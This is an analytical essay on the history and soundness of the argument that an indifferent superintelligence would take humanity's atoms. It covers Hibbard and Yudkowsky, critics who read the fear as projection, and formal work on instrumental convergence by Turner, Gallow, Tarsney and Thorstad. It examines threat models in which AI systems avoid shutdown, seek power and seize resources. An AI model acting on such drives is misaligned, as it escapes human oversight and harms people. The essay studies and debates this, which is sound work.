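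Hibbard also complained that he had been quoted unfairly. On 7 June he said that he no longer believed in hard-wiring the recognition of happiness, and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, which would, for example, count dead people as maximally unhappy so that the AI would never gain by killing miserable people. Yudkowsky called such additions "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He kept the 2001 passage because his editors wanted quotations from named people and it was clearer than anything in the later papers, but he offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply.

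Yudkowsky was also critical of his own earlier work. When Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't offhand think of a single positive proposal in it that he would still call correct. He did stand by some of its criticisms of other methods.

Two years later Yudkowsky retold the dispute in *Magical Categories*, where he described Hibbard's answer as "an indignant reply".

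### What Hibbard conceded

Hibbard eventually found a serious fault in his plan. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. By then he had replaced "happiness" with "long-term life satisfaction", but this doesn't help, because a machine that can redesign people can make them satisfied with almost anything. He called the fault an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and referred readers to a 2005 book by Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Hutter's own book thus contained the problem that Yudkowsky had wanted to use AIXI to illustrate.

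He still thought Yudkowsky's claim about the smiley faces was an error, but he now called it "moot" because the plan had failed for another reason.

The two failures would affect people differently. A machine built to produce tiny smiles has no use for human beings except as material. The machine in Hibbard's note needs them, because only humans can have the satisfaction it is meant to produce, so it would keep them alive in some altered and very contented form. His concession therefore supports the general point that a powerful machine will look for the easiest way to satisfy whatever measure it has, but it is not an example of indifference. If he was right about the smiley faces, a machine could go badly wrong without using people as material.

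The quarrel between Hibbard and Yudkowsky ended well enough. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's list of his writings and talks, says the paper that replaced his old plan won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at a conference in December 2012. The institute, where Yudkowsky worked, also made Hibbard a research associate that month.

### "Made out of atoms"

The draft that annoyed Hibbard became "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In it, Yudkowsky (2008) summed up the argument from indifference by writing that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

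The idea was already ten years old. Yudkowsky had written about "spare atoms" in 1998, and Bostrom had told Brown in 1999 that a slight advantage from taking the atoms could be enough. The sentence is new mainly in its treatment of motive. Science fiction had accustomed people to machines that hate humans, so a reader may be relieved to hear of one that doesn't. Yudkowsky immediately removes that relief, because a machine without hatred may also lack the affection that would have stopped it. He also doesn't specify the machine's goal, so "something else" covers paperclips, squiggles, smiley faces and the Riemann hypothesis.

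In the chapter, the sentence comes at the end of a passage about speed. Yudkowsky argues there that an AI with molecular nanotechnology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, so it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. People would die unless the AI took them into account when choosing the arrangement. Without this passage, the sentence suggests that the AI would target human bodies in particular, which are a negligible part of the available matter.

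Most people now read the sentence without the surrounding passage. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for preventing such disasters, quotes it to illustrate the claim that indifference alone could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky reused it in his definition of the paperclip maximizer.

He put the argument in economic terms in a list of questions for the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but it could make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The new wording is more exact than the old because an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, can be large or very small.

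## The view that the fear reflects the movement's own hopes

Some critics have focused on the people who imagined the machine, and see it as a reflection of the movement's own ambitions. The Extropians hoped to rebuild the planets as computers, and "Boundless Expansion" came first among their principles. Members of their list then warned that a machine might rebuild the planets for its own purposes rather than theirs.

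The critics claim that the fear grew out of the movement's hopes, and that people believe the argument because of what they want or what they are like. Some conclude from this that the argument is false. There is good evidence for the first claim and some for the second, but the argument could be sound even if both are true.

### Where the fear came from

In *The Extropian Creed*, published in September 2000, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had debated several Extropians and knew one well, praised their courage but objected to a libertarian politics that left little room for compassion. He quoted a 1993 exchange in which Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", so it didn't matter what they did. Dery said he wouldn't draw a parallel between failed reptiles and people at the bottom of society. Moravec replied, "But I would."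 Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

Goertzel had joined the list on a free thirty-day membership four or five years earlier. When he suggested that compassion might be an ethical universal, he received some abuse and a few rebuttals in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness. He let the membership lapse. Most of that period falls before the public archive begins, so his account is hard to check.

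According to Goertzel, Moravec also expected future superintelligent robots to find the fate of humans uninteresting. Goertzel himself feared a future still ruled by people, "cyborg despots" who would sell air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and quote the Extropians to excuse it. But he thought the Extropians were too marginal to impose their ideas on anybody.

Later critics think its ideas spread much further than that. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, beginning with transhumanism and Extropianism, which they hold responsible for much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) traces the values behind that race to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argues that AI developers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.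 Moravec's answer to Dery is the kind of evidence that would support such a lineage, but it is only one remark. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) also attacks the study of existential risk and the dream of settling space as parts of one outlook.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that a vision of abundance, immortality and trillions of people among the stars came first, and that some of the visionaries began to worry that the plan might backfire as AGI came closer. The order is right, but the worry started much earlier than this suggests. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about it in 1998 and 1999, when nobody was close to building AGI.

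In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label "TESCREAL" is informative. The historical claim doesn't depend on the label, because the same few people expressed both the hope and the fear in their messages to the lists. The hope also supplied one of the argument's premises, since people who already saw a planet as a badly arranged computer could easily imagine a machine that saw it the same way.

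Some of the material came from outside the movement, including the old stories about bargains with the devil and Hogan's novel about a computer. Minsky is less clearly an outside source, since Goertzel lists him among the well-known names behind the movement.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the feared AI resembles a different group, technology start-ups. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that every technology start-up wishes it could do what this AI does, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. He concludes that Silicon Valley has created "a devil in their own image".

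The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that Chiang was wrong about where the theory came from. It came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time, and the technology billionaires took it up later. The dates support Alexander. The Riemann example of 2001 also involves a mathematician's ambition rather than a company's. But Goertzel describes the Extropians as centred in California and overwhelmingly libertarian, so Chiang was closer to the truth than Alexander's reply suggests.

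### Why people believe it

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski makes the fullest psychological case in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk on his site Idle Words. He asks the audience to imagine people in robes coming to the door with an irrefutable argument that a flying saucer is on its way. Taking the "inside view" means judging their arguments, while taking the "outside view" means noticing the robes and the remote compound and concluding that they are a cult.

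He thinks that to an outsider, the fear of superintelligence looks like a religion for people who don't believe in God. Its believers expect a machine that is all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil. They say that the end is near, that they must act now, and that they need money. He counts four ways the belief offers immortality, including the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators kept backups.

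Cegłowski also thinks the believers have started to resemble the AI they fear. Bostrom's book lists six skills an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and Cegłowski says people in Silicon Valley seem to be using these as a checklist. He compares them to nine-year-olds in a tent who mistake their own shadows on the canvas for a monster.

Goertzel had suggested a gentler explanation, based on his friend Sasha Chislenko, a gifted programmer who found other people's feelings hard to read. The simple certainties of Extropianism seemed to give Chislenko some relief. Goertzel suspects that they do the same for others, but warns against generalizing about the movement's psychology from one man.

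Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, attacked what he called "Superlative" talk about technology in a series of essays in 2007. In the comments under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader called Utilitarian listed the views he took Carrico to hold, including that believers in the singularity are religious cultists and that the fear of advanced AI is a warped outgrowth of worries about computer viruses. Utilitarian found the second idea baffling, because people who worry about viruses aren't worrying about something with goals.

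Another commenter, jimf, recalled a man on SL4 who in 2004 reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI. According to jimf, nobody on the list found this particularly outrageous. If he remembered it correctly, at least some members had lost their sense of proportion.

These critics offer anecdotes and observations, some of them very sharp, but none measured whether people who crave growth or immortality are more easily persuaded by the argument than other people. Alexander is wary of such diagnoses for professional reasons. He gives the example of a patient who tells an amateur therapist that her husband hates their children. The therapist decides that she must be projecting her own hatred, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander adds that anyone can find resemblances, and illustrates this with a mock argument that Einstein's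 physics has stars that swallow everything around them because Einstein was himself a superstar who drew money away from the humanities.

The mailing lists provide a partial test of the idea that people feared their own desire for matter, and the results are mixed. Moravec, Brown and the young Yudkowsky wanted to use the most matter and were among the least alarmed. Yudkowsky became frightened only as he gave up the hope that a smarter mind would be a better one, which had delayed his fear by several years.

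The charge of projection fits den Otter much better. Chiang remarks that the billionaires saw nothing wrong with ruthless growth until someone else might be better at it, and den Otter wanted to become a Power himself while treating every other Power as an unacceptable threat. But unlike den Otter's argument, the argument from indifference doesn't depend on a machine that sees people as rivals, so the charge weakens it less.

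### Does the origin discredit the argument?

Suppose the psychological critics are completely right, and the movement would have believed the argument whether or not it was sound. Let T mean that the argument is sound and B that the movement believes it. The odds that it is sound, once you know that the movement believes it, are

P(T | B) / P(not T | B) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(B | T) / P(B | not T)].

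If the movement would have believed the argument whether or not it was true, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who would have given the argument one chance in ten without knowing who believed it should still give it one in ten. The diagnosis removes one reason to believe the argument, that some clever people believe it, but gives no reason to think it false.

Cegłowski also takes an outside view, arguing that people in robes who predict the end of the world have a very bad record, so a prediction that resembles theirs deserves low odds from the start. This is reasonable for someone with no time to examine the details, but it is hard to choose what to compare the prediction to. Alexander writes that some of the Hollywood celebrities who campaign about global warming behave appallingly, but that their behavior is not evidence about carbon dioxide. Cegłowski's own talk opens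 with the physicists at Los Alamos, who wondered whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. That idea also sounded like an apocalyptic fantasy, and the physicists settled it by calculation.

The history gives more reason to doubt particular premises. List members believed in Drexler's tiny machines partly because they wanted what the machines could do, including repairing their bodies and building their computers. When the same people say that a superintelligence could take the Earth apart within days, they are relying on a technology they had already hoped for, so it is fair to ask for better evidence than their confidence.

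Utilitarian told Carrico that "analysis of substance seems unavoidable". According to jimf, cultism made an impartial analysis from inside the movement impossible. Utilitarian answered that the people in question had no single guru and criticised one another a good deal, and called for more capable outsiders to examine the problem. If jimf is right about the insiders, such outsiders are more necessary, but he thought really smart people had better things to do.

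Most of the critics also offer arguments about the machine. Cegłowski gives eleven before he turns to the believers' characters. He argues that intelligence needn't bring ambition, since his brilliant roommate did nothing but lie around and play *World of Warcraft*. He expects a paperclip maximizer to spend its time writing poems about paperclips. Another of the eleven is that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming a reliable morality into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. That argument works against him, because many of the people he is mocking would agree with it.

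Chiang argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine "a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems". He evidently means this as a harmless alternative, but it closely resembles the machine in the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe. A commenter under Alexander's post said that if he cared only about theorems and had the power, he would rearrange other people's atoms into more of his own brain.

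Chiang also thinks a really intelligent machine would have insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea. But he says companies lack insight even though their managers are capable of it, because capitalism doesn't reward managers for using it. If he is right, a very capable system can contain all the necessary moral knowledge and still not act on it.

Several of Alexander's commenters thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to examine it. That description of the essay is mostly right, but Chiang also says that sincere fears needn't reflect a real threat. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can work out safety protocols, instead of a machine that is supposed to know everything. Someone who feared an indifferent superintelligence could recommend the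 same thing.

### Are companies already paperclip maximizers?

*Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (Mishra, 2025) reports the novelist Charles Stross's view that companies pursue profit as blindly as the machine in Bostrom's story pursues paperclips, and have already transformed the world by doing so. More recently, the writer Nicholas Carr has applied the comparison to humanity as a whole. *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes him as reading the story as a fable about "people making AIs", in which humanity strips the world of resources to improve its machines. Years earlier, according to The New Atlantis, Carr said he was left "yawning" by the idea that AI is the greatest threat to humanity.

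These complaints are about companies and the AI industry, and they could be correct whatever a superintelligence would do. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, turned the comparison into a logical objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She takes the usual argument for catastrophe and replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they can do things no individual can. The same reasoning implies that corporations will destroy the world, but people generally regard them as a manageable problem.

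Defenders usually answer that companies are made of people. A board of directors might ruin a river for profit, but its members would object to a plan that killed them too, and so would the staff who had to carry it out. Executives can go to prison for what they do on a company's behalf. The people who run other companies and governments are just as clever and think just as fast, so a company that turned on everyone else would meet opponents it couldn't outwit.

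A company is also less superhuman than it looks. It can design an airliner, which no single engineer could do, because it can divide the work, but strategy is harder to divide. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team that voted on its moves.

A simple model shows why adding people helps so little. Suppose the quality of one person's plan varies around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and that a company asks everyone for a plan and picks the best. The best plan averages about 131 with ten people and about 165 with a thousand, so a hundred times as many people improve it by roughly a quarter. Even this assumes that they all think independently and that the managers recognise the best plan. The company is also limited to plans that at least one of its people could have thought of, and a superintelligence might not be.

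Grace expected such replies. She says that if companies are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or single-minded enough, then the argument about AI has to include those factors. She is right about any version that goes straight from "superhuman" and "has the wrong goals" to catastrophe. The version from the mailing lists is stronger because it starts with a machine that can take the Earth apart whatever people do to stop it, which no company has ever been able to do. But its defenders then have to show that such a machine is possible, and it isn't enough to point out that a machine would be better than people at many things.

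The protections that defenders describe also depend on who does a company's work. One of Alexander's commenters thought that the most likely builders of a dangerous AI were companies that cared about little except money, which would make Chiang's complaint part of the same problem. A company that handed its work over to software would still face competitors and laws, but it would have fewer employees who could refuse an order.

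## Does almost every goal call for more resources?

The machines in the Riemann and paperclip examples always have some use for more matter, just as a company always has some use for more money. The third premise of the argument from indifference, that taking the Earth would serve the machine's goal, requires this to be true for most of the goals a superintelligence might have, and two examples can't establish that. Yudkowsky had listed some "convergent subgoals" in 2001, but mainly as a warning to designers. Two later writers turned the examples into a general claim about goals.

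### Drives and convergence

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers might therefore remove a drive if they knew about it and knew how. Omohundro also described some exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

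The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives* gives the usual argument that more resources help with almost any goal. Time, space, matter and usable energy can all become extra hardware, backups or protection. A spare computer, for example, would be as useful to a machine devoted to saving whales as to one devoted to counting sand.

Bostrom made the idea the second thesis of his 2012 paper, after the orthogonality thesis, and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list was much like Omohundro's: survival, keeping the same goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. If both theses are true, people can predict some of what a superintelligence will do even though they can't work out what it wants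 from the fact that it is intelligent.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied this argument to a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In a passage that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom wrote that such a machine would "in many situations" have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. He added that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

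Both men hedged. Bostrom wrote only of "many" situations and a "wide range" of goals. But he also inferred that an agent will probably do what would help it achieve its goals, and most of the later criticism concerns that inference.

### Stripping a region

In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made a mathematical model of the argument. The philosopher Christian Tarsney describes it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In this model, the world consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent decides how to divide its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the agent has at the next step.

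Suppose that people live in one region and the agent's goal depends only on what happens in other regions. If the agent can use two units of resources to strip the inhabited region and get five back, it has three more units to use in the regions its goal depends on. So the agent leaves the inhabited region alone only if stripping it would yield no net gain in resources, or if the agent has no use for the extra resources.

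This is a precise version of what Bostrom told Brown in 1999, and Brown could still reply that stripping the Earth wouldn't be worth the trouble. Tarsney objects more generally that a result based on particular rules about regions and resources gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

### Counting goals at a fork in the road

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead left the goal open and asked which actions would be best for most goals. Their paper, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, is the best-known attempt to prove something like instrumental convergence.

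A small example illustrates the main idea. A robot comes to a fork. The left road leads to a single end state, A, and the right road leads to a junction where the robot can choose between three end states, B, C and D. Each end state has a reward, the robot stays for ever in whichever one it reaches, and its time on the road doesn't matter. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right road is best with probability 3/4. With a thousand end states on the right instead of three, the probability would be 1,000/1,001.

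The theorem doesn't need the random draws. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The 9 lands on A in six of them and on B, C or D in the other eighteen, so three times as many orders favour the right road. This is what "most" means in the paper. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote among all the ways of rearranging the rewards, and they prove that under certain conditions the larger set of options gets at least as many votes as the smaller set.

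"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" argues that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because a machine that is switched off can't reach any other state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up on one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different positions. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

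Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average reward an agent could get from a given state if it acted perfectly, taken over many possible goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over goals. γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. The factor in front turns a total into something like a reward per step. If the rewards at the fork are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the robot is very patient, A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of about 3/4.

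The action that leads to more power is not always the best one for most goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a place from which the agent can settle in any of three states, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The first action gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is best only if the agent most wants the state that the second action can't reach, which happens one time in three. For the other goals, the second action is better because it is more direct.

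### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Rewards depend only on the states the agent visits.
- The agent acts perfectly.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, as B, C and D contain a copy of A.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

The version that covers Pac-Man also assumes that only the long-run average reward matters, so that delays cost nothing.

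Turner and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They noted that real tasks usually hide part of the world from the agent, that trained systems rarely act perfectly, and that designers don't assign rewards at random. They wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to take resources from others.

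*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the result from perfect agents to nearly perfect ones. In the fork, for example, an agent that always gets within 0.1 of the best available reward averages at least 0.65 from the junction and at most 0.5 from A, so the junction still gives it more power.

A larger problem is that the results may not apply to trained systems, and Turner himself later came to doubt that they do. Training uses rewards to adjust a system, but the resulting system need not try to get as much reward as possible. It might instead have picked up habits that earned reward during training. In that case, a theorem about which actions would bring the most reward is a poor guide to what the system will do.

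### A machine that wants a million paperclips

Calculating the digits of pi and making as many paperclips as possible are goals with no end point. An obvious precaution is to give an AI a limited goal instead, but Bostrom thought in *Superintelligence* that this might not help.

Suppose a machine wants at least a million paperclips and doesn't care about any beyond that. It makes them, counts them, and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has a million. The remaining 0.1 per cent covers the chance that its camera is faulty, some of the paperclips are too bent to qualify, or it has miscounted. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the machine's expected score is 0.999. It can raise that score by counting again, building a better camera, or making some spares.

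If each extra unit of resources halves the remaining doubt, the first unit is worth 0.0005, the second 0.00025, and so on. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If using more matter has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do, it will keep going. A machine whose goal was just a million paperclips could end up covering the Earth with equipment for counting them.

Now charge the machine a cost *c* for each unit. After it has used *r* units, its position is worth

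1 − 0.001 × (1/2)^r − c × r.

The machine takes another unit only if the gain in certainty is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.0001, it takes three units, because the third adds 0.000125 and a fourth would add only 0.0000625. It then leaves the rest of the world alone.

This solves the problem on paper, and it might work in practice for a small, familiar task. If making the paperclips takes a thousand units, any penalty between 0.0005 and 0.00099 per unit lets the machine do the job but stops it from checking any further. But the designers have to know a good deal in advance. If the penalty is too high, the machine won't make any paperclips, and if it is too low, how much the machine takes depends on how quickly checking reduces its doubt. At a penalty of a trillionth per unit, a machine whose doubt halves with each unit spent on checking stops after 29 units. If its doubt after *r* units is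 instead 0.001/(1 + r), it stops after about 31,600.

It is also hard to define a unit of resource use. A machine penalized for the matter it owns can borrow some, persuade people to do the counting, or build a second machine that has no penalty. The designers might close these loopholes by penalizing it for all the resources that anyone in the world uses, but people use a lot of resources, and the machine could then reduce its penalty by getting rid of people. The designers want to penalize the use of things that matter to people, but to write that down they would need to say what matters to people, which is the problem they hoped to avoid by asking for only a million paperclips.

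Another idea is to build a machine that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of achieving its goal and doesn't try to raise the odds further. Such a machine wouldn't need to take the Earth apart, but it could still do so, because a plan that uses the whole planet also meets the standard. Its choice would depend on something else in its design, such as the order in which it considers plans.

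Gallow suggests a self-limiting goal, in which a superintelligence called Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the milk, so Sia has a reason to do neither. The designers don't have to invent a unit for this delay because it is already measured in time.

Haste doesn't always protect people, though. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once. Fetching milk is safe because it is a short errand, but on a big job, a machine in a hurry has a reason to use everything it can reach.

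### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's main objection applies to unlimited goals too. He distinguishes between resources being useful to have and being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take too much of his time and would probably fail. A defender might reply that a superintelligence could get rich with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that the superintelligence would face few drawbacks is already assuming something about its desires.

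To find out what follows without such assumptions, Gallow gives Sia random desires. He assigns each complete way the world could go a number for how much she wants it. Each number is random, independent of the others, and as likely to fall any given amount above a shared average as below it. He then proves that in any single choice between two actions, such as continuing to calculate pi or stopping to use humanity's atoms, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

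When Sia has three or more options, she is more likely to choose some than others. Under a slightly stronger assumption about her desires, she is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, she chooses among three actions with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. But he sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would do afterwards.

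Gallow finds two tendencies that fit the older arguments better. In many decisions Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, as Bostrom and Omohundro expected. She also tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which she sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are four prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, she waits on the first day with probability 3/4.

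Gallow denies that this amounts to a desire for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to choose it, even though each round has a one in six chance of killing her. He also points out that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will choose either.

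His mathematics is a good reply to anyone who claims to know nothing about a machine's goals but still predicts that it will take everything. But the coin-toss result is about a single choice, and resources are useful mainly for later choices. His random desires are also very different from the goals in the examples. Sia might love one world and hate another that differs from it only in the position of a teaspoon. A paperclip maximizer regards all worlds with the same number of paperclips as equally good, so it can reach its goal by many routes, and matter helps with nearly all of them. People who build a machine to get something done will probably want it to care more about the result than about the position of every teaspoon. Defenders of convergence should admit that they need this substantive assumption about goals.

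### How much of the thesis survives

Tarsney gives the best formal answer to Gallow. He agrees that earlier writers had not proved a general version of the thesis, and he tries to find the part of it that is true. In his model, an agent chooses between situations, and in each situation it can bring about certain outcomes with certain probabilities. An agent is more powerful if it has a wider range of probabilities to choose from.

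Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Without a power station, a machine can give any one of them a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for each of the others. With the power station, it can raise its favourite to 0.8, which leaves the others 0.1 each. If the machine values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected value is 0.7 without the power station and 0.85 with it. Tarsney proves that when extra power widens an agent's range of options in every direction like this, the agent will choose it whatever its goals are, unless it values all outcomes equally.

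The machine will also take risks to get the power. It should try to seize the power station as long as the chance that the attempt leads to the outcome worth 0 is below about 17 per cent.

Tarsney qualifies this claim because real choices rarely widen an agent's range in every direction. Usually they give it one ability at the expense of another. In a simple example with four possible outcomes, an agent can choose between two kinds of power. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. A boost lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster should choose the veto, because its probability of avoiding the disaster is then 1, compared with 5/6 under the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the boost, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2, compared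 with 1/3 under the veto. Predicting which kind of power an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

The exception is an agent that could get almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want this power unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks that convergence may have rather little predictive value in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is dangerous.

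He also leaves open whether one agent's power has to come at the expense of others. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An indifferent superintelligence and the people whose planet it wanted would be in that position.

### What the theorems do not show

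The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that even proving machines will pursue power would not show that they will cause a catastrophe. Most people pursue some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe requires machines to pursue power to the point where humanity permanently loses control of its future.

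Thorstad says that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good reason not to expect every capable agent to behave like a paperclip maximizer. It doesn't refute the claim about resources, because the money would still help him. He holds back because he cares about other people, and the argument from indifference is about a machine that doesn't. His example shows that the argument's second premise, that the machine's goal gives no weight to human life, needs a separate argument because convergence can't support it.

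Thorstad's criticism of the theorem by Turner and colleagues is more damaging. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the road, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If someone shuffled these values among the four actions, the highest value would land on a crime three times out of four, so most goals favour a crime by the theorem's way of counting. But this doesn't make Thorstad likely to commit one, because he didn't get his values by shuffling.

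He also shows that the count depends on how one describes the world. One could replace A, the state of being switched off, with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states that a machine can move around in for ever but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, the left road at the fork leads to nine of the twelve end states, so it is now best with probability 3/4. If the theorem predicts what machines will do, then engineers can make them safe by adding a Dreamland. But a clever machine might see that all the Dreamland states amount to the same thing, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict what it would do.

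A defender should accept this and give up the counting. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips in the real world has no use for Dreamland, however many rooms Dreamland has, because none of them contains a paperclip. The same reasoning gives the machine a reason to avoid being switched off. This argument doesn't need a theorem about most goals, only that the machine has a goal in the outside world that it can advance better by staying on.

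How likely such a machine is, and how little it would care about people, depends on how people build it. Thorstad points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goal but be harmless. He expects that a superintelligence with reasonable training and some capacity to learn about morality would conclude that it should shut itself down rather than disempower humanity. It may well reach that conclusion, and language models can already explain why such acts are wrong. But to act on the conclusion, it would also have to want to do what is right, and in 2002 Yudkowsky gave up the idea that knowing what is right leads to wanting to do it.

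Tarsney, who was replying to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, doesn't claim that real machines will have anything like random goals. He thinks it's unclear how hard it will be to give them good goals. He also says the exact probability hardly matters for deciding whether to worry, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason.

### From "useful" to "everything"

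In the notation used earlier for Bostrom's reply to Brown, a machine takes the atoms if V > C + H, where V is what they add to its goal, C is what it gives up to get them and H is the weight it gives to the people who would die. The arguments for convergence make it plausible that V is positive for a wide range of goals, but they don't show that C is small or that H is zero. A machine that finds more resources useful may still have good reasons to leave most of them alone.

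The size of the gap depends on the goal and on how much resistance the machine expects. Suppose a machine could try to seize the whole world, but would lose all its paperclips if it failed. A machine that wants a million paperclips, and is 99.9 per cent sure it has them, should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent. A machine that has a million but wants as many as possible, and could make 10^20 from the Earth, should try if its chance of success is better than one in a hundred trillion.

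A limited goal therefore protects people from a machine they could probably stop. It would protect them from a machine that was certain to win only if taking the world had some other drawback that outweighed the benefit of removing the last 0.1 per cent of doubt.

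## Would the human share be worth taking?

Writers mostly agree that people live on a very small part of the solar system. Some conclude that a superintelligence would leave that part alone, while others think it would take everything.

### Earth's share

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's orbit, at a distance *d*, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where *R* is its radius, so its share of the light is

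πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

With *R* at 6,371 km and *d* at 149.6 million km, that comes to 4.5×10^-10, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Earth's share of the matter is larger. The eight planets together have the mass of about 447 Earths, most of it in Jupiter, so Earth makes up 0.2 per cent. But Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium. The four rocky planets have the mass of 1.98 Earths, so Earth accounts for about half of the mass in rocky planets.

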